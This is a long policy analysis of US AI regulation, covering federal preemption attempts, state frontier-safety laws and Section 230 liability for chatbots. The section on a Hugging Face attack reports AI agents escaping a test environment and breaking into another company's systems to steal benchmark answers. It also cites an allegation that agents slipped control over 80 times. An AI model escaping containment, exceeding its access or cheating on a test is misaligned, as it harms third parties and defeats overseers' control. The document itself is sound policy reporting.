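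Anthropic's draft fits none of the three explanations well. Lenient audits would not burden rivals much, and a company seeking delay would not have written a bill. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch" and wants to protect itself. The ban on any other agency suspending a model supports this view, because it would prevent another order like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. People who think the platform comparison fails would expect a company that fears arbitrary power to seek such a ban. But the ban would also protect a reckless developer from a justified order.

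The most consistent pattern across these cases is that the companies have accepted duties to test, publish and report more readily than anyone else's power to stop them. Altman's 2023 proposal and Anthropic's June 2026 framework are the exceptions, and OpenAI and Anthropic each later proposed something weaker. The companies' motives matter less for judging Washington than for judging the companies themselves. Officials who let a developer decide whether to release a model are deferring to it even if its executives are sincere, and Congress could have accepted Altman's 2023 offer whatever his reasons.

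The three federal bills under consideration in December 2026 would each let the government block a dangerous model. Whether developers support these bills is a better test of whether they want regulation than any speech so far. A developer that campaigned for one of them without first weakening that power would be hard to accuse of trying to delay regulation.

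## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. The comparison deserves a close check because advocates of light-touch regulation seldom name a specific statute they want Congress to copy.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework had opposed new taxes on internet commerce, and Congress agreed the following year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) explains that states and local governments could not introduce taxes on internet access for three years from October 1, 1998. In practice, this mainly kept sales tax off households' monthly internet bills. States could still charge ordinary sales taxes on electronic commerce, but not "multiple or discriminatory"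 taxes. A tax was multiple if two states taxed the same sale and neither gave credit for tax paid to the other. It was discriminatory if, for example, a book was taxed at a higher rate on a bookstore's website than in its store.

Thirteen states already taxed internet access, and the Act let them continue. U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) also withheld its protection from internet providers that failed to offer customers software that could screen out material harmful to minors, and from commercial websites that published such material without restricting minors' access.

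The moratorium Congress enacted covers only taxes. According to the House Committee on Commerce's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), the bill the committee approved that June would also have barred federal and state regulators from controlling the price of internet access.

It was also supposed to be temporary. Congress extended it eight times and then made it permanent in February 2016, when the Senate approved the change 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser. Some extensions changed its terms. In 2004, for instance, Congress broadened the ban to cover DSL, a form of broadband that some states had been taxing as a telephone service, and let states tax internet phone calls. States that had kept their old taxes lost the right to collect them after June 30, 2020.

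### The ten-year ban of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ban on state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by DLA Piper. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214, after adding an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported.

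The choice of a budget bill was tactical, because a budget "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*.

Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding for extending high-speed internet. The bill would add $500 million to the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, and states that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted this version.

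Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, disagreed about how much money was at risk. Cruz called the pause voluntary and said it did not target existing grants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). But *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) identified a clause that would have let the Commerce Department take back a state's entire broadband grant if the state accepted any of the new money and later broke the condition, even by accident. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million from the program and several AI laws. Bullock and Arnold also thought that companies could probably sue to enforce the pause, so states could not rely on a lenient Commerce Department.

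Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states (Insurance Journal, 2025), and a pause on state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). The opposition was much broader and included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors (Inside Privacy).

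Marsha Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz at the end of June that cut the ban to five years. It would also have let states keep enforcing general laws on subjects such as child safety online, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, Reason reported. Courts would have had to decide which laws met that test.

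Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She told her colleagues that the Senate had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. In the early hours of July 1, senators, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole bill, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

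The margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by backing a measure that was going to fail, and Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, opposes such bans but attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the contortions that the budget rules required, and doesn't think it shows that nearly every senator rejects the idea. The House vote isn't a clear measure of support either, since members were mostly voting on tax cuts.

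### How well the tax precedent fits

Supporters of the ban worried about a patchwork of state laws. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. They imagine New York and Illinois each passing a frontier model law with its own reports and audits. A company could cope with either law, but the costs of both would add up, especially for a small developer. They argue that Congress removed similar barriers in the 1990s so that a national internet market could grow, citing the tax act as one example.

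The number of bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. Alvarez also blames the industry for part of the patchwork, writing that large technology companies have opposed the federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. But she accepts that small firms may have some reason to worry about compliance. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, shared those worries and supported the ban.

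The two measures differ most in breadth. The 1998 act dealt with a few kinds of tax, while the 2025 ban would have reached rules on AI in hiring, health care, housing and elections. The ban's definition of an "automated decision system" included any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. Alvarez thinks the definitions could have covered almost any computational tool. Hung (2026) similarly contrasts displacing a conflicting state rule with threatening to "erase the space for any local voice".

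Frazier and Thierer agree that the definitions were broad but stress an exception for laws that treat AI like any other system doing a comparable job. A state could still punish a lender for discriminating, whether or not the lender used software. The exception is substantial for ordinary business uses of AI but much less useful for regulating frontier models, because no older system is comparable to a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities. A state that wanted developers to publish safety plans for such models would have had to wait for Congress.

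Critics' complaint that the ban offered no federal rules in return is weaker. The tax act didn't offer any either, and Frazier and Thierer are right that Congress sometimes left a field unregulated on purpose. But blocking a tax deprives a state of revenue, whereas blocking a safety law may leave people exposed to the danger it addressed. Frazier and Thierer also cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped states from keeping companies out of telecommunications, but that industry already had a federal regulator, which AI lacks.

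Alvarez praises the tax ban for having an end date, but Congress repeatedly postponed that date and eventually removed it. Anyone offering a "temporary" ban on state AI laws has to explain why it would end differently. The tax ban's short terms were still useful because each renewal gave Congress a chance to correct the law, as it did with DSL and internet phone calls. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would have run until 2035 without a scheduled chance to correct it. Alvarez points out that large language models did not exist ten years before the proposal.

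The 1998 act let states keep most taxes they were already collecting, at least for a time, while the AI ban would have stopped them from enforcing laws they had already passed. Cruz's first version dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez thinks this could have blocked a Utah law that covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

State and local governments paid for the tax ban, which made internet connections cheaper for households. Mazerov (2016), in *State Implications of a Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act*, estimated that a permanent ban would cost the six states still taxing internet access about $500 million a year and prevent the other states with sales taxes from collecting about $6.5 billion a year. The $6.5 billion is an upper limit because those states would collect that much only if all of them taxed internet access.

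The ban on state AI laws would have hurt the people those laws would have protected. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to Congress before the vote. She said the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The states also had less say than in 1998, when Congress gave them and local governments 8 of the 19 seats on a commission to study internet taxation. Alvarez complains that in 2025 Congress never sought testimony from the state officials who had already passed AI laws.

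The tax act shows that Congress can displace state law without putting anything in its place. It would be a good model for a ban on state taxes that single out AI, but it gives little support for suspending most state laws on a whole technology.

### The executive order of December 2025

In September 2025 a House Republican introduced another temporary moratorium on state AI laws, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). In November House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump supported the idea on social media. Neither proposal had become law when Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

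Since an order can't override a state statute, this one put pressure on states in other ways. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave instructions to several parts of the government:

- The attorney general was to create a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to broadband money meant for anything other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
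- Other agencies were to consider denying discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless the states agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

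Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubts that much of this would survive in court. One theory for the lawsuits is that state AI laws burden trade between states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. But in a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, which the main AI laws don't do. Supporters of the theory rely instead on a 1970 case that lets courts weigh a law's burdens against its local benefits. That case concerned an Arizona rule about where to pack cantaloupes, and the Court distinguished the rule from safety laws. To strike down New York's RAISE Act on this basis, a judge would have to reject the state legislature's view that the law makes people safer.

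The task force can also argue that a state law conflicts with federal regulations. Light federal regulation weakens this argument, because the federal government has written so few rules for AI that state laws have little to conflict with.

The FCC and the FTC would also struggle to override state AI laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications, and Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who calls stretching its powers to cover AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility". As far as Bullock can tell, the FTC has never used the ban on deception to override a state's civil rights or consumer law. The order said Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. But that law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it is hard to see why complying would require false results.

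Bullock considers the threat to withhold money the most likely to work. Congress set a formula for the broadband grants and did not tell the Commerce Department to use them against AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against similar conditions, which tied transportation grants to cooperation with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes the department's decisions very hard to overturn without evidence of fraud, corruption or misconduct. Even a state that won might wait years for its money. On June 30, 2026, about $20 billion in broadband funds was still on hold, and the official in charge, Arielle Roth, told the House to expect guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

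Bullock cites two conservative writers who noted during the 2025 fight that small rural states need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. The threat of losing it is therefore weakest against the states whose laws matter most to frontier developers. A leaked draft of the order attacked California's S.B. 53 by name, but the final version criticized only Colorado's law.

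Colorado has since repealed that law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the repealed law was still the main example in the administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against the law in April, but the repeal is weak evidence that federal pressure works, because Polis, who had signed the law, later disliked it enough to back the ban in Congress to get rid of it.

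### Preemption in the bills of 2026

The order also told White House advisers to draft a bill that would displace state laws conflicting with the administration's policy, except those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. The order named some subjects for a national framework, including censorship and copyright. The White House's March 2026 proposal to Congress left states their general powers to protect children and consumers. It also included some federal policy, which the 2025 ban did not. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

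The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 4, 2026, offered states a better trade. Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have federal safety duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

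The draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

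The Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported that technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. Some safety groups also thought the ban would reach further than its sponsors intended. Their concern is reasonable because rules about using a model can also affect how it is developed. A state law requiring chatbots not to encourage self-harm seems to regulate use, but the developer might have to train the model differently to comply.

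Even so, the draft was closer to the 1998 act than the 2025 ban had been. It had the same three-year term as the act and covered a more limited subject than the ban. Unlike the tax act, it also came with federal rules. Its sponsors had evidently taken the 99 to 1 vote into account.

Supporters of federal preemption were still asking for more than many people would accept. In July, the FRONTIER Act would still have preempted state laws on frontier models, but all three leading bills in December, including Trahan's revised version of the act, would leave stronger state laws in place.

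### Deference in Congress and the White House

Congress had an opportunity to protect AI developers from state regulation and refused it. This counts against the claim that Washington is treating them like internet platforms, which Congress shielded from many state laws in 1996. But leaving state laws in place is easier than regulating, because legislators don't have to agree on what the rules should be. Blackburn defended state laws because she thought Congress could not write its own. Senators who wanted strict federal rules could side with senators who wanted none but disliked Washington overriding the states, and that coalition has not produced a federal AI law.

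Senate procedure also favors existing law, since preemption outside a budget bill needs 60 votes. Deadlock in Congress has benefited internet platforms by keeping Section 230 in force, but it helps AI developers less because it also leaves in force the AI laws that states have already passed.

The White House has been far more consistent in trying to block state AI laws. Its advisers supported the 2025 ban, Trump backed the attempt to use the defense bill, and the White House then issued the order and the March proposal. Whenever it set out its own terms, it called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the order tried to restrain states before any standard existed. This is deference under the test of whether the government limits other regulators without replacing them. The effort has failed mainly because the president cannot displace state law on his own.

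Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes preemption on the White House's terms less likely. A bargain is still possible, since three Democrats helped release the June draft. Until Congress acts, the administration can still sue states and delay their grants, and a state legislature has to consider both risks even if it expects to win in court.

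## State laws as a counterweight

Congress has refused to preempt state AI laws, so they remain the only US statutes written specifically for frontier developers. How far they make up for federal restraint depends on what they require and whether states can enforce them. States also passed laws on internet platforms, earlier than many people remember, and the new AI laws reuse two of the methods from those laws.

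### What states did about platforms

California began regulating how companies handle personal data before the platform era. From July 2003, companies had to tell Californians when an intruder obtained their unencrypted personal data. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint sent such notices to about 35,000 Californians and then, after an outcry, to more than 100,000 people in other states. Other legislatures copied the law, and by 2018 every state had one. From July 2004, California also required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Few companies wrote a separate policy for one state, so this was in practice a national rule, but it put almost no limit on what the policy could allow, and a website could comply by disclosing that it shared all the data it collected.

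State attorneys general had little law to work with on child safety, so they negotiated with the platforms. In January 2008 MySpace, then the country's most popular social network, signed an agreement with the attorneys general of 49 states, and Facebook signed a similar one in May. MySpace promised, among other things, to make teenagers' profiles private by default. Attorneys general Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Roy Cooper of North Carolina led the talks for the states. Texas refused to sign because MySpace had not committed to checking users' ages. MySpace set up a task force on age checks, but the task force found no technology that would solve the problem.

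Illinois passed a much tougher law in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and legislators worried about what would happen to the prints. The law required companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it let individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Legislators didn't have Facebook in mind, but in 2015 Illinois users sued the company under the law over a feature that recognized faces in photos and suggested names for them. Facebook offered $550 million, the judge doubted that it was enough, and in 2021 he approved a settlement of $650 million. Later that year Facebook shut the feature down and said it would delete more than a billion face templates, though Illinois wasn't the only source of pressure, because regulators elsewhere were objecting too. Texas passed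 a similar law in 2009, which only its attorney general can enforce. The state sued over the same feature in 2022, and Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

### Why states held back until 2018

Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, and courts applied it even to state criminal laws. In 2012, Washington State passed a law to punish websites that ran advertisements for sex with children, but the classified-ad site Backpage sued and a federal judge blocked it. In July 2013, 47 attorneys general asked Congress to add "or State" to Section 230's exception for federal criminal law, so that they could enforce their own criminal laws against websites. Congress did not act until 2018, when it created a narrower exception for sex trafficking. Congress had also used a weaker federal law to override California's ban on spam just before the ban was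 due to take effect in 2004.

States mostly lacked the power to act on speech and crime, but no federal law stopped them from passing a general privacy law. None did before 2018, because they lacked the political will. California acted that year only because Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a stricter measure on the ballot. Legislators passed their own version within days so that he would withdraw his. A year earlier, the same legislature had let a narrower bill on internet providers die.

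### From S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

California's first frontier bill, S.B. 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and required them to be able to shut their models down. According to CSIS, it would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

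The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it with S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

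The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier version would eventually have required annual outside audits, with a delay to let an auditing industry develop, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill grew weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

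New York followed a similar course. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine to $3 million and removed the ban. Illinois enacted S.B. 315 in 2026 and kept the audit duty that the other two states had dropped. The three laws define who is covered in much the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but some duties differ.

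| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional | Required |
| Filing ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
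| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

New York is preparing to enforce its law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services opened registration for developers in November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

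### Colorado's retreat

Colorado tried to regulate the use of AI more broadly. Its 2024 law required both developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Polis signed it but stated reservations. In a special session, the legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026. After the lawsuit that the Justice Department joined, legislators repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one.

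Colorado fits a pattern that CSIS found among frontier bills, in which the strictest proposals failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. But Colorado's law was a harder case politically because it would have reached ordinary employers and lenders, including many that had only bought the software, while S.B. 53 applies to a handful of very large companies.

### The Hugging Face attack

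In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported.

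California had set up incident reports for just this sort of event, but S.B. 53 didn't require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Under the state laws, most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody had been hurt. By contrast, the theft of data was enough to trigger California's breach law of 2003. The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

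Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, S.B. 1047, and he has a good case. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own had clearly increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed whether the attack did that, but they would have had to make the argument.

California turned to laws much older than S.B. 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, citing the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public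 about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies.

These claims haven't been tested at trial. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, an ordinary investigation got more information from the company than the reporting system had. But it did not get everything. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents.

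Republican-governed Florida sued before California did, taking OpenAI and Sam Altman to court on June 1 over the safety of ChatGPT. The suit makes ten claims, four of them for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In 2008, the state attorneys general accepted promises from MySpace and Facebook rather than suing them.

### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

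Supporters of S.B. 53 accept that it builds on what companies were already doing. A press release from Wiener's office says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. Making the commitments law has some value, because companies could publicly show that they had met only about half of their 2023 promises to the White House. Some of the bill's duties also go beyond those promises, especially the reports on internal use, which matter more now that agents have caused damage before their models went on sale.

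In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first accusation that a developer had violated S.B. 53, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). Before the law took effect in 2026, an outside group could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary commitment.

But under S.B. 53, a company may still rewrite its framework, much as it could a privacy policy, if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law makes retreats from safety commitments easier to see but doesn't stop them. In July, KQED reports, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, warned that many were quietly walking back their commitments. S.B. 53 had been in force for more than six months by then.

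A disclosure law can still burden a company enough for the company to fight it. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI would have had little reason to sue if the law had only required it to repeat what it already published.

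### What states can inspect

None of the three frontier laws sets up a state laboratory to test models. California's emergency office receives summaries that the developers write themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach as a way to learn about a fast-changing technology before setting detailed rules, but says California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the state has so far relied on developers' accounts more than it has checked them.

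Audits could narrow the gap. Illinois will require them for frontier developers, and in September Newsom signed a law requiring independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes that requirement as the only one of its kind in the country. But an auditor can check for dangerous abilities only if the developer gives it enough access. States also cannot see the classified intelligence that federal testers use, so they would struggle to judge how useful a model would be to a foreign military.

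### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The frontier laws place few duties on small firms. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but most of the duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws are also similar enough that one framework, with small changes, can satisfy all of them. A large developer that always reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

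Companies are more worried about the laws still to come. IAPP reported that Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said in 2025 that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable" because the laws shared concepts, but that a patchwork of frontier laws would be "really damaging". So far frontier laws have developed much as privacy laws did, with later states borrowing from California. The objection to a patchwork is stronger for laws on the use of AI. In 2026 California's legislature alone passed bills on dismissals, workplace surveillance, medical software, psychotherapy by chatbot and actors generated by AI. A small company that sells hiring software in twenty states could face twenty versions of a rule that barely affects a frontier developer.

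### Earlier, but with smaller penalties

States have acted on AI much sooner than they did on platforms. Newsom signed S.B. 53 less than three years after ChatGPT's release, while California's general privacy law came fourteen years after Facebook's founding. One reason is that state legislators have stopped expecting Congress to act. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who wrote his state's AI law, told IAPP that Congress had long been unable to pass "super complicated, technical things". States also still have the power to regulate AI. In 2013, state attorneys general asked Congress to restore authority that Section 230 had taken away. In November 2025, 36 of them wrote to Congress to defend authority they still had (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

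The state AI laws are not clearly stronger than the state laws that platforms faced. They regulate how developers manage their most dangerous products, which no state attempted with platforms before 2016. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that S.B. 53 fully covers. The biometric laws of Illinois and Texas set much smaller sums per violation, but the possible total was enormous because Facebook had millions of users in each state.

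State laws have had a clearer effect on Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the bipartisan draft of June 2026 closely tracks the three state laws, including the computing threshold and California's deadlines for incident reports. The draft improved on them in one respect, by requiring developers to report incidents even if no actual harm had occurred. That wording was written a month before the Hugging Face attack and might well have covered it.

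The attack has reopened questions that Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047 seemed to have settled. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, asked the state to strengthen S.B. 53, the blogger Goryachev reports. On December 7, 2026, state senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A bill from Senator Josh Becker, which Bonta is sponsoring, would cap the computing power that large developers devote to building more capable systems and require monthly reports on how they use it, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Both proposals go well beyond disclosure, and the cap would restrict development more directly than anything in S.B. 1047. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decision will fall to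 his successor.

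## Liability for harm: Section 230 and AI developers

Section 230 protects online services from liability for other people's content, but a chatbot generates its own, so someone it harms can probably sue the company that built it. By early December 2026, no appellate court had settled the question, but OpenAI alone had faced more than two dozen lawsuits over harm from its products.

### How Section 230 became so broad

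Section 230 bars treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information only when that information is "provided by another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service that helps create a post therefore loses protection for it.

Before 1996, courts distinguished publishers, such as newspapers, from distributors, such as bookstores. A publisher was liable for any libel it printed, while a distributor was liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a distributor and dismissed a libel suit because the company had not known about the statements. Inserra points out that this gave services a reason to stay ignorant of what they carried.

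At first it was unclear whether Section 230 left distributors' liability in place. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, someone posted ads on America Online for goods celebrating the attack and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Angry callers threatened him. AOL took posts down when he complained, but new ones kept appearing, and he sued the company for doing too little. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protected AOL even after Zeran had warned it. The court feared that a service with millions of users would severely restrict what they could post if it risked liability for every message.

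Inserra thinks the court read the statute faithfully. Carson sets out the opposite view, that the court went far beyond what Congress intended. Carson also notes that later courts extended the protection to product design and to algorithms that promote posts.

Under a test from a later case, Barnes v. Yahoo!, courts now usually ask whether the defendant is an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else created the content. A site and its users can also create content together. Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop those answers by requiring them, so it had no immunity from housing discrimination claims about them. It kept its immunity for whatever users wrote in an open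 comment box. The court's test was whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Backpage, a classified-ad site, eventually lost its protection for a similar reason, after it had rewritten ads to hide that they were illegal.

### One false claim, published three ways

Suppose a user falsely writes on a social network that a dentist, Ann Cole, went to prison for fraud. Cole can sue the user, but Section 230 protects the network, even if it leaves the post up after she sends proof that the claim is false.

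Someone then searches for her name, and the search engine shows the sentence from the post under a link. The search company is probably safe too. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google from liability for an automatic excerpt that made a man appear to have been involved in a case of indecency with a child.

If the search engine instead uses AI to write a summary, the answer depends on what the summary adds. If the AI merely condenses the post, the company can argue that the information still came from the user. If it mixes in another dentist's conviction, the company has created the false part itself. Techdirt reports that a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content after they confused two publishers with disreputable businesses. German law doesn't bind American judges, though. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, reports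 that American lawyers are divided over whether such summaries are a better kind of search result or the company's own speech.

Finally, someone asks a chatbot about Cole and it invents the conviction. Nobody else supplied the claim, so the developer has no other provider to point to. Cole can sue the developer, but she still has to prove defamation, including that the developer was at fault.

### Whether the law covers generative AI

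Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, think it does not protect chatbots. Both opposed extending it to chatbots in 2023, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 is Not Fit for AI*. The article also cites a congressional report from that year that describes whether Section 230 covers chatbots as undecided. Cox and Wyden's opinion may influence judges, but what two legislators say 27 years after the law passed is weak evidence of what Congress enacted.

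Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendation of terrorist videos. He said AI could now write poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so would not be protected. Gorsuch offered this as an assumption while testing an argument about search engines, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, though people often cite the remark as if it were a ruling.

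Carson relies on the statute's wording. He argues that the company chooses a model's training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs, so it is responsible at least "in part" for what the model writes. He would still protect a platform that only hosts a post its user wrote with AI. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies free speech, also thinks Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, as he explains in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

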